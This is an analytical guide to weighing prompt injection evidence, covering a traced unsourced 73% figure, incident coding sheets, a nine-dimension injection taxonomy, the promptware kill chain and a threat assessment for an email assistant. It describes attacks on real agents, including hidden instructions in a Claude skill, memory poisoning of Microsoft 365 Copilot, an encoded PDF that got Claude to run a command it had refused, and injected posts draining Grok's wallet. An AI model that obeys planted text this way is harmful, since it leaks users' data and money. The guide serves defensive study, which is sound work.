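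SoftwareSeni similarly changes the meaning of Unit 42's report on injections in live web pages, writing that the team documented 22 techniques "in real deployments, not research labs". Unit 42 found the injections on real pages but could rarely see whether one had succeeded against a deployed AI system. The word "deployments" makes these hostile pages sound like compromised products.

In both cases, comparing the sources' verbs is a quick check. If the first source says that researchers *found* text and a later one says that the text *hijacked* something, the hijacking claim needs a source of its own.

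### The 73% that nobody can place

Many websites state that 73% of AI systems in use have prompt injection weaknesses. This would be among the most valuable figures in the field if security auditors had tested a representative sample of deployed systems, since most other tests cover models or a few named products.

Vectra AI, Prem AI, Intelligibberish (2026), the security site Hive Security, AI for Orgs' *AI Security Threat Report* (2026) and the company ENERGENAI all repeat the number, but they disagree about what it means and where it came from.

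| Page | The claim | Credited to |
|---|---|---|
| Vectra AI | Injection "appears in over 73%" of deployments assessed in security audits | OWASP |
| Prem AI | It appears in 73% of deployments assessed in security audits | OWASP |
| Intelligibberish | It appears in over 73% of deployments assessed in security audits | Vectra AI |
| Hive Security | 73% of deployments assessed in 2025 had "exploitable" vulnerabilities | OWASP |
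| ENERGENAI | 73% of all production AI systems are vulnerable | OWASP's 2026 list |
| SoftwareSeni | An audit found weaknesses in 73% of deployments, whatever the model | Cisco |
| AI for Orgs | 73% of production deployments are vulnerable | Cisco, under a label naming OWASP |

These claims mean different things. "Appears in" could mean that auditors saw attacks, or that they found systems open to attack. "Exploitable" implies that somebody tested whether the weakness could be used. ENERGENAI leaves out the audits, so a figure for audited systems becomes a figure for every system in use. AI for Orgs labels its version "High Confidence".

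ENERGENAI's attribution to OWASP's 2026 list can't be right. OWASP published that list on 4 August, but a copy of the same post on another site, TIAMAT's *The 73% Problem*, is dated 10 March. The two copies count as one source. ENERGENAI describes TIAMAT as an "autonomous AI security analyst", so an AI system may have produced the citation.

The credit to Cisco is doubtful too. Cisco publishes an annual report on AI security, and Help Net Security's *Enterprises are racing to secure agentic AI deployments* reports its finding that 29% of organisations felt prepared to secure the agents they planned to deploy. That figure comes from a survey, not an auditor's tests. Vectra AI cites the same Cisco report for the 29% but credits the 73% to OWASP. It would probably have credited Cisco for both figures if the 73% had also come from that report.

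Shared details suggest that several of these pages have a common source. Vectra AI, Prem AI and Hive Security all follow the 73% with the same second figure, that only 34.7% of organisations have deployed dedicated defences. They are unlikely to have chosen the same pair of numbers independently. ENERGENAI, by contrast, says 67% of enterprise teams have defences.

The best clue to the claim's original source is a page by another security firm, Obsidian Security's *Prompt Injection Attacks on AI Agents*. It attributes a nearly identical sentence to OWASP's 2025 list, but with no percentage, saying only that prompt injection appears "consistently across production AI deployments assessed during security audits". Either somebody added the number to Obsidian's sentence, or Obsidian later removed it. Dated copies of the page in a web archive might show which.

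The "over 73%" figure may also have come from a misread attack success rate. SoftwareSeni separately reports that layered defences cut attack success from 73.2% to 8.7% in controlled studies, and a writer could have mistaken the share of attacks that succeeded for the share of systems with a weakness. No document connects the two figures, so this is only a guess, and the similarity may be a coincidence.

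The trail ends with two organisations named and no audit identified. An analyst should record the 73% as a claim without a known source and leave it out of any calculation. It could become usable if someone found the original audit and it reported how many systems the auditors tested, how they chose them and what they counted as a weakness. That definition matters a great deal, because 73% might be low if the auditors counted every assistant that ever obeyed a planted sentence, but would be alarming if they counted only systems from which they could steal data.

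OWASP's August 2026 findings sound very different. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*, practitioners again ranked prompt injection first, but it wouldn't have made the top ten on recorded incidents alone. OWASP explains that teams work hard to stop injections, so fewer successful attacks reach public databases. Attackers may also prefer other methods, or victims may not notice the attacks. The 73% could still be right, since a weakness can be common even when recorded attacks are rare. But anyone citing OWASP on how common prompt injection is can trace the August finding to a named, dated publication.

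## Coding cases so that they can be compared

Even after an analyst has merged duplicate reports, two entries labelled "prompt injection" may have little in common. Brodt and colleagues list 36 studies and incidents, including these two. In November 2024 someone posing as an administrator typed messages to an AI agent called Freysa until it sent them $47,000 in cryptocurrency. In August 2025 researchers published an attack that began with instructions in the title of a Google Calendar invitation. When the user later thanked Google's assistant, it opened a Zoom link and streamed video of the user. The two attacks differ in how the text arrived, what the victim had to do and what the attacker gained.

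Researchers have classified prompt injection attacks in many incompatible ways. *PIAtlas* (Damianakis and Psounis, 2026) compares 44 schemes, some based on the attacker's goal and others on the route the text takes or the stage the attack reaches. Of the 1,488 categories in these schemes, 779 concern how the attack text is constructed and 709 concern something else. The same attack may therefore be labelled "email attack" in one dataset and "data theft" in another. Coding avoids this problem by recording the same facts about every case in separate fields.

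### A coding sheet

The sheet below has eight fields, which are enough for most comparisons.

| Field | What to record |
|---|---|
| Product and version | The product, its model, and the dates when the vulnerable version was in use |
| Entry point | Where the model read the text, such as an email, a web page or a chat message |
| Privileges | What the system could read and do, including other systems it could reach |
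| User action needed | What the victim had to do, such as ask for a summary, click a link or approve a command |
| Goal | What the attacker wanted the system to do |
| Outcome | What the system did, and who lost what |
| Success rate | Successes and attempts as whole numbers, with the number of tries per goal |
| Evidence type | Demonstration, attempt, confirmed compromise or confirmed harm, and who could see the records |

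Any field can also contain "not published", which means that no public source gives the answer. An entry of "none" under "user action needed" instead means that someone has established that the attack works without user action.

Goal and outcome need separate fields because some attacks fail. *The Anatomy of a Prompt Injection* (McHugh, 2026) codes a malware sample from June 2025 that contained an instruction for AI analysis tools to answer "NO MALWARE DETECTED". The goal was a false verdict, but none of the models that the security firm Check Point tested gave one. An analyst who recorded only the goal might count the sample as a successful evasion.

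McHugh recommends recording a range of success rates instead of a yes or no, because the same text can work on one run and fail on the next. This suits tests, but the public record of a real incident often describes one success without showing how many attempts failed, so the accurate entry for the success rate is usually "not published".

Some cases will not fit fixed fields. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) lists how to balance structured categories with open-ended reporting as an unresolved question. A sensible compromise is to keep the fields short and add space for notes, including the source and date of each entry.

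### Nine ways in which injections differ

Chang and colleagues, several of whom work at the Microsoft Security Response Center, published a more detailed scheme for indirect injections in 2026. It has nine dimensions with two values each. They included a dimension only if changing its value affects which defences can work, what those defences must observe, or what they assume.

| Dimension | Possible values | Example |
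|---|---|---|
| Source label | Untrusted or trusted | Trusted: an employee's email, where the assistant trusts internal mail |
| Fragmentation | One payload or several | Several: one web page has a coding agent start a file server, and another has it open the server to the internet |
| Presentation visibility | Visible or hidden | Hidden: a comment in a web page's code that browsers don't display |
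| Instruction interpretability | Readable or needs decoding | Needs decoding: an instruction written in Base64, a way of encoding text |
| Conditionality | Unconditional or conditional | Conditional: forward the invoice only if the user asks to pay it |
| Agent state modification | No lasting change or a lasting change | Lasting change: save a rule to send the attacker every future invoice |
| Topic relation | Off-topic or on-topic | On-topic: report a lower total when the user asks for a summary of an invoice |
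| Intended effect | Different actions or only different content | Different actions: pay an invoice that the user only wanted summarised |
| Original-task completion | Disrupted or preserved | Preserved: send a report to the user's supervisor as requested, and also to the attacker |

Coding all nine dimensions requires more than the attack text. The last three depend on what the user asked for, and the source label depends on which senders or files the system trusts. The labels describe what the attacker intended, so a failed attack gets the same labels as a successful one.

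Chang and colleagues coded six attacks that researchers had demonstrated on real systems, and no two have the same set of labels. The two least alike differ on six of the nine dimensions. In one of these two, a researcher put an invisible instruction in a skill, a file of instructions that users install for Claude, and Claude ran the attacker's command. The source was trusted, the text was hidden, and the attack disrupted the user's task.

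In the other case, a document about Albert Einstein contained visible instructions for Microsoft 365 Copilot. Copilot wrote the summary the user wanted and asked whether it was helpful. When the user answered, Copilot stored a malicious instruction in its memory, and that instruction affected later conversations. This source was untrusted, but the attack depended on the user's reply, changed the assistant's memory and left the original task intact. Scanning installed files for invisible characters would help against the malicious skill but not against the Einstein document.

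The two most similar attacks differ on only one dimension, whether the text needed decoding. One used a GitHub issue to make an agent copy private files into a public pull request. The other used a PDF of setup instructions to make Claude run a destructive command, which it had refused to run when the command was in plain text. Because attacks with nearly identical labels can have such different outcomes, the nine dimensions can't replace the outcome field.

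The remaining two attacks depended heavily on the surrounding system. In one, two web pages each supplied half of the instructions that made the coding agent Devin expose its files to the internet. In the other, a spreadsheet cell made a command-line assistant print a hidden code containing other customers' data. The assistant only had to produce this text, because the Mac's Terminal program then sent the data out.

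Chang and colleagues chose these six attacks because they differ, so they show how varied injections can be but can't be used to estimate how varied they usually are. Four of the six also come from one person, Johann Rehberger, who writes the blog Embrace The Red.

### What benchmarks leave untested

Chang and colleagues also applied the scheme to nine benchmarks, including AgentDojo, LLMail-Inject and a set of attacks from Dziemian and colleagues' competition. Most of the benchmarks concentrate on attacks with a single visible payload in plain language, no condition and no lasting effect on the agent. Hidden text, split payloads and attacks on memory appear mainly in benchmarks built to study them. A large number of attack texts doesn't guarantee variety. LLMail-Inject has 208,095 texts, but they all belong to four scenarios, which determine the attacker's goal.

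The researchers then checked which properties occur together. Nine dimensions make 36 pairs, and each pair has four possible combinations of values, for a total of 144. Nineteen of these combinations (13.2%) appear in no benchmark. Of the 36 that combine two less common values, such as a split payload with a condition, 15 (41.7%) are untested, compared with 4 of the other 108.

Even the 13.2% is a generous measure of coverage, because a combination counts as covered if it appears in any of the nine benchmarks, and the developers of a defence may have used only one. Real attacks can also combine more than two unusual properties. The Einstein document had four: a condition, a lasting change, an effect on content only, and a preserved task. There are 512 possible sets of the nine labels, and a defence could be tested on every pair of values without being tested on the Einstein document's set.

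An analyst applying a laboratory result to a real case should code both and compare the labels. A low attack success rate on one-off, visible instructions is weak evidence that a defence will stop an attack that plants a rule in memory to take effect later. If the labels match, the result is relevant, but the product, its privileges and the attacker's effort may still differ.

The 40 AgentDojo variants that Chang and colleagues generated suggest how large the gap can be. All were conditional, on-topic and aimed only at content. With no added defence, the attack success rate for GPT-4o mini rose from 0% on the original cases to 45% on the variants. For the open model Llama 3.3 70B, it rose from 5% to 25%. Some variants also had different user tasks and success tests, so the three labels may not account for the whole increase.

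### Whether coders agree

Codes are useful for comparison only if different coders would assign the same ones. Chang and colleagues built an automatic labeller and checked it against human labels on 1,049 cases from three benchmarks, using four OpenAI models in turn. The automatic and human labels agreed completely on fragmentation and interpretability, but fixed rules, not the models, assigned those two labels. The researchers left out the source label because they had not assessed which sources each system trusted.

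Agreement on the other dimensions varied with the model and the type of task. The newer models generally did better than GPT-5.4-mini on topic relation and task completion, especially in banking tasks. Topic relation was hard to code partly because a coder has to decide how broad a topic is. Under the researchers' rules, booking a hotel and booking a flight are different topics, but another coder might reasonably code both as travel.

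Some disagreements came more from the coding rules than from mistakes. One attack text told an assistant to cancel an appointment if the answer to a question was −1, then asked for the result of 0 − 1. GPT-5.6-Luna labelled the attack conditional because it contained a condition. The human label was unconditional because the attacker had made sure the condition would be met. Both readings are defensible, but a dataset that mixes them can't be used to count conditional attacks.

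Chang and colleagues don't report how often two people agreed, so it is unclear whether the models did worse than a second human would have. Damianakis and Psounis acknowledge a similar limitation in their work, where one person supplied all the human labels they used to check the automatic ones.

For a few dozen incidents, two people can code every case separately and report their agreement for each field, since an overall figure could hide a field on which they rarely agree. A model is also cheap enough to use as an extra coder. GPT-5.6-Luna labelled all 1,049 cases for an estimated $0.91.

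### The promptware kill chain

Brodt and colleagues (January 2026) sort attacks by how far they get. They call hostile prompts "promptware", by analogy with malware, and divide an attack into stages. Their first version had five stages and a later one has seven:

1. **Initial access:** the hostile text enters the model's input.
2. **Privilege escalation:** the attacker gets past the model's safety training or another control.
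3. **Reconnaissance:** the hijacked system finds out what it can reach.
4. **Persistence:** the hostile text remains available for later sessions.
5. **Command and control:** the system fetches new orders from the attacker.
6. **Lateral movement:** the attack spreads to other users, programs or devices.
7. **Actions on objective:** the system does what the attacker ultimately wanted, such as sending out data.

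An attack can skip stages of the kill chain. The chain is useful for planning defences because it shows where a defender could still stop an attack after an injection succeeds. For instance, Brodt and colleagues found no defences aimed at reconnaissance. The nine dimensions are better for choosing tests because they describe the properties a defence has to handle.

The two schemes can also classify the same case differently. Brodt and colleagues count EchoLeak as persistent because the hostile email stays in the mailbox, where Copilot may retrieve it again. Under the nine dimensions, it would probably be coded as making no lasting change, because the attacker didn't try to alter Copilot's memory or settings. Nine of the 36 cases are persistent only in Brodt and colleagues' weaker sense.

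"Privilege escalation" is ambiguous too. McHugh distinguishes between getting a model to do something it would otherwise refuse and misusing permissions that an agent already has, and puts EchoLeak mainly in the second category. Both can count as the same stage in the kill chain.

### Did attacks become more complex?

The case table in Brodt and colleagues' paper is mostly a record of research. Researchers, security firms or journalists carried out 35 of the 36 attacks, some of them on experimental systems. Rehberger accounts for 12, and three come from the research group of one of the paper's authors.

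The exception is Freysa, a public game in which players paid to message an agent and tried to persuade it to release its prize money. The winner was an outsider who took real money, but the game invited players to do this, so the table contains at most one attack by a hostile party and arguably none.

Two other mentions of theft need careful reading. The row on ChatGPT's search feature describes tests by *The Guardian*, although a note in the reference list mentions a "documented cryptocurrency theft". The text also cites a theft from AIXBT, a trading agent that isn't among the 36 cases, as an example of financial harm. However, another of the paper's references attributes that theft to unauthorised access to a dashboard.

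The paper reports 21 attacks with four or more stages in its abstract and 15 in its introduction, but the rows of its case table add up to 22. The count of 15 covers only 2025 and January 2026. The following figures come from the case table.

| Period | Cases | Four or more stages | Five stages | Average number of stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 2.7 |
| 2024 | 12 | 7 (58%) | 3 (25%) | 3.8 |
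| 2025 to January 2026 | 21 | 15 (71%) | 6 (29%) | 4.0 |

Brodt and colleagues conclude that attacks have evolved from simple exploits into campaigns with many steps. Most of the increase in the share of many-step attacks came between 2023 and 2024, but 2023 has only three cases. The later rise from 58% to 71% is small for groups of this size, and recoding three of the 21 recent cases would erase it. The longest attacks had five stages in both March 2024 and January 2026.

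Another possible explanation is that researchers published more ambitious demonstrations. A web page that could hijack a chatbot was news in 2023, but by 2025 a researcher needed something more impressive to attract attention. All three attacks from the author's own group have five stages, which suggests that people interested in long attacks tend to build them. Brodt and colleagues point out that products also gained more permissions and the ability to run code, which made longer attacks possible.

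The table can't distinguish between these explanations, because all of them predict longer demonstrations. It supports the claim that researchers have shown longer attacks since 2023, but it is almost no evidence about what criminals do. Studying criminals' attacks would require a dated set of hostile cases, coded by the same rules. Google's scan of the web found little sign of the advanced data-theft prompts that researchers had published, which is weak evidence that attackers were behind researchers.

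### Two cases on the sheet

The unauthorised release of Cline and the theft from Grok's wallet show how the coding sheet works with incomplete evidence.

| Field | Cline, February 2026 | Grok and Bankr, May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Product and version | Claude sorting bug reports for Cline, from 21 December to 9 February | Grok on X, with a wallet from Bankr |
| Entry point | Probably the title of a GitHub issue; wording not published | A public post to Grok; wording not published |
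| Privileges | Could run commands and shared a cache with a job that held publishing keys | Could trigger transfers, because Bankr treated its replies as orders |
| User action needed | None for the injection; users then installed the release | None |
| Goal | Not published | Take cryptocurrency |
| Outcome | A release that installed another agent on users' machines | A loss of about $174,000 |
| Success rate | Not published; worked every time in a researcher's private copy | Not published |
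| Evidence type | Confirmed harm, but only a probable injection | Confirmed harm, with injection named as the cause by the company |

The completed fields show a similarity that is hard to see in the two stories. In both cases, a stranger could post text in public, an AI system would read it without anyone's approval, and that system could trigger something far more serious than its job required. For Cline, this assumes the injection happened as the evidence suggests.

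The success rates can't be compared, because the attacker may have emptied Grok's wallet on the first try or after a hundred failed posts. An analyst who entered 100% for Grok because the only known attempt succeeded would imply, without evidence, that Grok was as easy to hijack as Claude was in the researcher's tests.

When the text of an attack is missing, coding can create a false difference between cases. Suppose an analyst accepts the second-hand reports that the message to Grok was in Morse code and codes it as "needs decoding". Nobody has published the text used against Cline, so that field is blank. If the analyst reads the blank as "no decoding needed", the sheet will show one disguised attack and one in plain language. It is better to enter "not published" for both and mention the reports of Morse code in the notes.

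### Why a blank is not a "no"

Coding missing information as "no" also distorts totals. Suppose an analyst has ten incidents. The attackers disguised the injected text in two and used plain language in three, and nobody has published the wording in the other five. Counting the five blanks as "no" puts the share of disguised attacks at 20%, while leaving them out puts it at 40%. The true share could be anywhere from 20% to 70%, so the analyst should report that range and the number of blanks.

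Leaving out cases with blank fields is safe only if they resemble the rest, and they often won't. For example, a vendor has more reason to withhold the wording of an attack that still works than of one it has blocked. The cases with published wording may therefore include too many old or easily filtered attacks.

Fields about how an attack worked are also blank much more often than fields about its outcome, because they depend on records that are often unavailable. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, point out that AI incident databases rely on voluntary, mostly public information and usually leave out sensitive material, such as an agent's written reasoning, that could help explain how an injection succeeded. Ezell and colleagues want developers to keep activity logs and details of an agent's tools, and to give them to investigators on request.

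This makes comparisons between demonstrations and real incidents especially unreliable. Researchers describe each step of a demonstration because the steps are their result, whereas the victim of a real attack may know only what was stolen. In the case table by Brodt and colleagues, a dash means that a stage was not observed. In a demonstration, a dash is good evidence that the stage was absent, but in a theft it may mean that nobody recorded it. An analyst who counts every dash as an absence will find that real attacks are simpler than demonstrations, whether or not that is true.

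A "no" is justified if someone checked or if the product made a "yes" impossible. Chang and colleagues similarly rule out a lasting change when an assistant can't store anything between sessions. Where they lack the facts, their labeller marks the dimension as "insufficient information". McHugh uses "null" for a part that an attack doesn't have. For example, the malware sample had no way to send data back to its author, because the author wanted only a false verdict.

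It also helps to note who might have the information needed to fill in a blank. For example, X may still hold a copy of the deleted post to Grok, but the best record of the Cline injection may no longer exist.

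## Combining the sources into a threat picture

Coding makes cases comparable, but much of the evidence on prompt injection consists of attack success rates, vulnerability records and counts of web pages. An analyst can't add these together because they measure different things. It is better to assess the four claims separately: an attack is possible, it works on a product, attackers attempt it, and it has caused harm. For each claim, the analyst can ask which sources can support it and in which direction they tend to err.

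| Source | Possible | Works on a product | Attempted | Caused harm | Usual bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Papers on attacks | Yes | If the researchers attacked the product | No | No | Overstates, because failed attacks often go unpublished |
| Papers on defences | Yes | Rarely | No | No | Understates, because fixed lists flatter defences |
| Vulnerability records | Yes | Yes, for the versions named | Rarely | Rarely | Understates the number of flaws; can overstate the danger of each |
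| AI companies' tests | Yes | Yes, for the settings tested | Only with data from live use | No | Usually understates, though a stress test can overstate |
| Security firms' findings | Yes | If they tested the product | Yes | Rarely | Overstates |
| Scans of the web | No | No | Yes | No | Understates attempts; overstates hostility if pranks count |
| Incident reports | Yes | Yes | Yes | If someone checked the records | Understates the number of incidents; often overstates single cases |
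| Expert rankings | No | No | No | No | Depends on who votes |

Averaging a source that overstates the threat with one that understates it doesn't cancel their biases, because nobody knows the size of either error. Knowing the direction of a source's usual bias is still useful, because a finding that goes against it deserves more weight. One example is Proofpoint's admission that criminals rarely use injected emails.

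### When agreement adds confidence

Two sources that agree are stronger evidence than one only if they could have been wrong independently of each other. Suppose, with invented figures, that a claim has a 20% chance of being true, and that a report of it is three times as likely to appear if the claim is true as if it is false. The odds start at 1 to 4. One report raises them to 3 to 4, or a 43% chance. A second report with its own evidence raises them to 9 to 4, or 69%. But if the second report only repeats the first, it would have appeared whether or not the claim was true, so the chance stays at 43%.

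The idea that prompt injection is the top risk for AI applications has many apparent supporters, but four of them trace back to one organisation, OWASP. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026) opens by calling prompt injection one of the top security risks for agents, and cites OWASP. David C cites an earlier edition of OWASP's ranking. SC Media's *Prompt injection remains top LLM threat, OWASP report finds* credits Infosecurity Magazine, which was reporting on OWASP's list.

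Looser connections between sources are harder to spot. Brodt and colleagues cite David C's post, David C thanks Johann Rehberger for discussions, and Rehberger's demonstrations make up 12 of the 36 cases that Brodt and colleagues analyse. They may all be right, but they didn't reach their views independently.

Independent sources can also share a blind spot. Google scanned web pages and Proofpoint studied criminal forums, and both concluded that attackers were still experimenting. Their agreement adds confidence about what attackers do in public, but very little about what happens inside company mailboxes, which neither examined.

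### What five published incidents can mean

An incident is published only if someone notices it, an investigator traces it to injection, the victim or vendor reports it, and the report becomes public. The number of published incidents therefore equals the true number multiplied by the probability of each step, given that the incident got through the steps before it.

Suppose there are five published incidents (all the figures in this example are invented). If the combined chance of an incident being published is 20%, the best estimate of the true number is 5 ÷ 0.20 = 25. If it is 2%, the estimate is 250. A chance of two thirds at each of the four steps gives a combined chance of about 20%, while three eighths at each step gives about 2%. Two sensible analysts could easily disagree by that much about each step, and so disagree tenfold about the total.

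A record with no published incidents has the same weakness. If incidents come to light independently, each with a combined chance of 20%, then finding none rules out totals above about 13 at the usual 95% confidence level. If the chance is 2%, it rules out only totals above about 150.

Some kinds of incident are also more likely to become public than others. A theft on a public blockchain, like the one from Grok's wallet, is much easier to notice than a false memory planted in an assistant. Multiplying the published cases by 5 or 50 would therefore give a total with too many public thefts relative to quiet manipulations. It would also multiply any mistakes in the count, so the analyst should remove demonstrations and duplicates first.

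Trends in published incidents can also mislead. If the count doubles in a year, attacks may have doubled, or investigators may have traced twice as large a share of them.

### Estimating unseen cases from two lists

If two organisations compile lists of incidents independently, the overlap between the lists gives an estimate of the total number of incidents, including those both have missed. Ecologists use the same method to estimate animal populations. The estimated total is N = n1 × n2 / m, where n1 and n2 are the numbers of cases on the two lists and m is the number on both.

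Suppose a vendor's support team has a list of 20 incidents, a group of insurers has a list of 15, and 6 incidents are on both. The insurers have found 6 of the vendor's 20, or 30%. If they have also found 30% of all incidents, their 15 cases are 30% of 50, which is what the formula gives: 20 × 15 / 6 = 50. The two lists contain 29 different incidents, so about 21 are on neither.

If the insurers copy six more cases from the vendor's list, their list grows to 21 and the overlap to 12, so the estimate falls to 20 × 21 / 12 = 35. The lists still contain 29 different incidents, but the estimated number of unseen incidents drops from 21 to 6. If the insurers copied all the vendor's remaining cases, the estimate would fall to 29, and the estimated number of unseen incidents to zero.

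This makes the method a poor fit for the public collections. The AI Incident Database and the OECD's monitor both depend on published reports, so a famous case will probably be in both and an obscure one in neither. The overlap will then be too large and the estimate too low, even if neither copies the other. Lists with different specialities make the estimate too high, because they overlap too little. A list of cryptocurrency thefts and a list of attacks on coding agents would hardly overlap, even if both were complete.

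The estimate is also sensitive to small errors when the lists have few cases in common. If the vendor and the insurers shared 4 cases instead of 6, perhaps because someone missed two matches, the estimate would be 75 instead of 50. Comparing lists also cannot reveal incidents that nobody noticed, since those could not be on either list. The method would work best on lists that come from separate kinds of record, such as a vendor's logs and its customers' own investigations, but those are rarely public.

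### How OWASP ranked prompt injection first

OWASP put prompt injection first in its 2026 list of risks for language-model applications, as it had in earlier editions. This edition is the first to use incident data as well as votes. According to ReversingLabs, the project's leaders collected 7,714 records from public vulnerability databases and a database of AI harms, and automatic classifiers sorted the 6,639 (86%) that had enough detail. Practitioners' votes counted for three quarters of the ranking and the records for one quarter, because the leaders didn't want one noisy year of data to override the vote.

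Prompt injection came first in the votes but outside the top ten on the records, and it is unclear how these results combine to put it first overall. If OWASP had averaged ranks, weighting votes at 0.75 and records at 0.25, prompt injection would have scored at best 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 11 = 3.5. Disclosure of sensitive information is second on the list, and Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026) describes it as the one entry where votes and data fully agree. If it came second on both, it would have scored 2 and ranked above prompt injection. OWASP may have averaged scores instead of ranks, with prompt injection far ahead in the votes, or its leaders may have applied their own judgement.

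OWASP says that strong defences keep the count low, and calls this the "defense effect". It may be right, but we can't tell from the count. A high count would have looked like evidence of danger, and under this explanation a low count is compatible with danger too. Testing the explanation would take other data, such as the number of injections that companies block, or a comparison between well-defended and poorly defended products.

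The way OWASP sorted the records could also explain part of the gap. Vulnerability databases include many flaws that nobody has exploited, so calling the whole collection "incidents" overstates what it contains. A classifier might reasonably put Microsoft's record on the Copilot flaw, or Cline's advisory, in other categories, because neither describes an injection. The Grok theft could go under excessive agency, which rose from sixth to third in 2026.

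Voters who sell or manage defences may overrate the problem they work on, but they may also see attacks that are never recorded in a database. The OWASP GenAI Security Project (2026) promoted the list in the same announcement as four new industry sponsors, and the project's founder, Steve Wilson, is an executive at the security firm Exabeam. Prompt injection's first place is good evidence that practitioners take it seriously, but it doesn't measure how often attacks succeed.

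### MITRE ATLAS and the NCSC's warning

MITRE ATLAS grades each attack technique by the strongest evidence that someone has used it, not by how much risk it poses. MITRE ATLAS's *Updates* (2025) defines a technique as "feasible" if it has worked in research, "demonstrated" if it has worked in an exercise on a realistic system, and "realized" if a threat actor has used it in a real incident. PromptRiskDB's copy of the prompt injection entry lists the top grade, "realized". Cunningham (2026), of MITRE, describes a filter for these grades, which should help analysts separate attackers' techniques from researchers' ideas.

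A single real incident is enough for the top grade, "realized", so the grade doesn't show how often attacks happen. The entry also covers both direct and indirect injection, so the grade could be based on a case in which someone typed hostile instructions into a public chatbot, even if no outsider had ever hijacked an email assistant.

The case studies behind ATLAS are few and carefully selected. Trend Micro, promoting its own contribution, wrote that ATLAS had accepted only 31 since 2020. Security firms supply some of them. Zenity Labs contributed one in which an outsider's text makes Microsoft 365 Copilot give an employee fraudulent bank details for a supplier. MITRE has also used the word "incident" broadly. In an earlier announcement, it described case studies of incidents that "users or security researchers discovered", including a flaw in ChatGPT's plugins.

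In the NCSC's warning, David C argues mainly from how language models work. This argument doesn't depend on the number of victims, and it strongly supports the claim that attacks will remain possible.

David C also makes a weaker argument, a forecast based on the history of SQL injection. Researchers described SQL injection in the 1990s, but attacks peaked only around 2010, after many websites had come to depend on SQL without protecting themselves. Safer defaults came only after a decade of break-ins. David C warns that a similar wave of breaches may follow if companies build AI into most of their applications without planning for injection. That is plausible, but one precedent can't show how likely it is, and analysts tend to remember the vulnerabilities that turned out badly.

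### The International AI Safety Report

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) drew on guidance from more than 100 experts, including nominees of over 30 countries and international organisations. It charts the developer-reported proportion of prompt injection attacks that succeeded within ten attempts for each of the major models it covers, released between May 2024 and August 2025. The rates fell over time but remained relatively high.

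The chart's evidence is narrower than the list of contributors suggests. Its caption credits Zou and colleagues, as cited by Anthropic. Elsewhere, Bengio and colleagues cite the same source for a collection of more than 60,000 successful attacks, which matches the competition described in *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment*. The chart therefore seems to depend on one family of attacks and one company's account of the results. Expert review makes the chart more likely to represent this source correctly, but it doesn't add a second source.

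An update published the previous November, the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), also highlighted the falling rates. Help Net Security's *Attackers keep finding new ways to fool AI* gives a success rate of about 50% when attackers have ten attempts. This is the same measure, so the figure may well come from the same source, and an analyst should check before counting it as separate confirmation.

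Newer research suggests the fall applies mainly to attacks that don't adapt. *BrowseSafe++* (2026) tested seven agents on 1,024 tasks involving web content. The original injections succeeded on between 0.49% and 4.00% of tasks, depending on the agent. When an automated attacker could revise them and make up to 64 attempts per task, the range rose to between 30.66% and 95.41%. Some of that increase comes from the extra attempts, but a real attacker can also try repeatedly.

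*Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* describes a stronger attacker, a group of AI agents that share notes while searching for prompt injections that work. More capable models appeared to be much better at this teamwork, so the progress that makes models harder to fool may also make them better attackers. The researchers suggest that leading models might remain vulnerable for this reason. Overall, current models resist familiar attacks much better than the models of 2024 did, but a persistent attacker can still often succeed.

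### Scarce harm and ample warning

People who know this evidence still disagree about how worried to be. Those who stress how little harm has been documented can point out that four years after the attack was named, only a handful of public cases involve a hostile party and a real loss. Google, which found mostly crude injections on the web, suggests this is because the attacks were difficult and hijacked systems often couldn't carry out harmful actions reliably. If ordinary phishing is easier and works, a company with a limited budget should deal with phishing first.

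The best reply is that the public record would look much the same if there were many more victims. The reasons Google gives may also stop applying. Its researchers expect the scale and sophistication of attempts to grow, because agents can now do more for an attacker and automation makes attacks cheaper.

Brodt and colleagues argue that demonstrations on real products are sufficient warning, and describe the threat as "not merely theoretical". Ariel Fogel, an OWASP contributor at the security firm Pillar Security, takes a similar view. *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns* (Poireault, 2026) reports Fogel's argument that companies are deploying agents faster than they can control them. Fogel adds that familiar safeguards can fail once an agent is doing the work. In some attacks, lists of approved commands helped the attacker because the agent already had permission to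 run everything the attack required.

A demonstration leaves out most of the work a criminal attack requires. A researcher can choose the product, spend weeks on it and stop after one success, but a criminal also has to find a victim and make money from the result. Many demonstrated attacks may therefore never be worth the effort. Treating every demonstration as equally serious also leaves readers with no way to decide which ones to act on.

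Much of the disagreement disappears when people discuss a particular decision. Demonstrations are enough to justify making an email assistant ask before it sends anything to a stranger, because the precaution takes a few clicks and the attack it prevents could expose a whole mailbox. But demonstrations don't provide enough evidence to tell a board of directors that companies are already losing data this way on a large scale.

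The remaining disagreement is about how soon attackers will catch up with researchers. In April 2026, Google predicted growth in attacks. The Hacker News' 20 summaries from July to September contained no confirmed compromise by a hostile party. This is only slight evidence against a rapid rise, because few incidents become public.

### An assistant that reads outside email

Suppose a firm with 400 employees has an assistant that reads all incoming email, searches mailboxes and shared files, and sends messages without asking anyone. In December 2026, the firm wants to know whether an email from an outsider will make the assistant send company data outside the firm during 2027.

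The answer needs one scale for how probable a claim is and another for how good the evidence is. On the first scale, "almost certain" means above 95%, "likely" means 60% to 90%, and "very unlikely" means below 10%. On the second, high confidence means that independent sources agree and that new evidence probably won't change the judgement much. Low confidence means that one new fact could change it completely.

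| Claim | Main evidence | Judgement | Confidence | What would change it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An email can hijack an assistant like this | The LLMail-Inject contest; David C's account of how models work | Almost certain | High | A design in which text from outsiders can't affect which tools the assistant uses |
| A skilled, persistent attacker could hijack this one | EchoLeak and MemGhost; the adaptive attacks in *BrowseSafe++* | Likely | Moderate | A demanding adaptive test of the firm's own setup in which every attack fails |
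| Someone will send the firm an injected email in 2027 | Barracuda's phishing emails; the tools Proofpoint found for sale | Likely | Low | A search of the firm's past email |
| The assistant will send company data to an attacker in 2027 | Little known harm by this route; harm by other routes at Grok and probably Cline | Very unlikely | Low | A confirmed theft from a similar firm, or suspicious actions in the assistant's logs |

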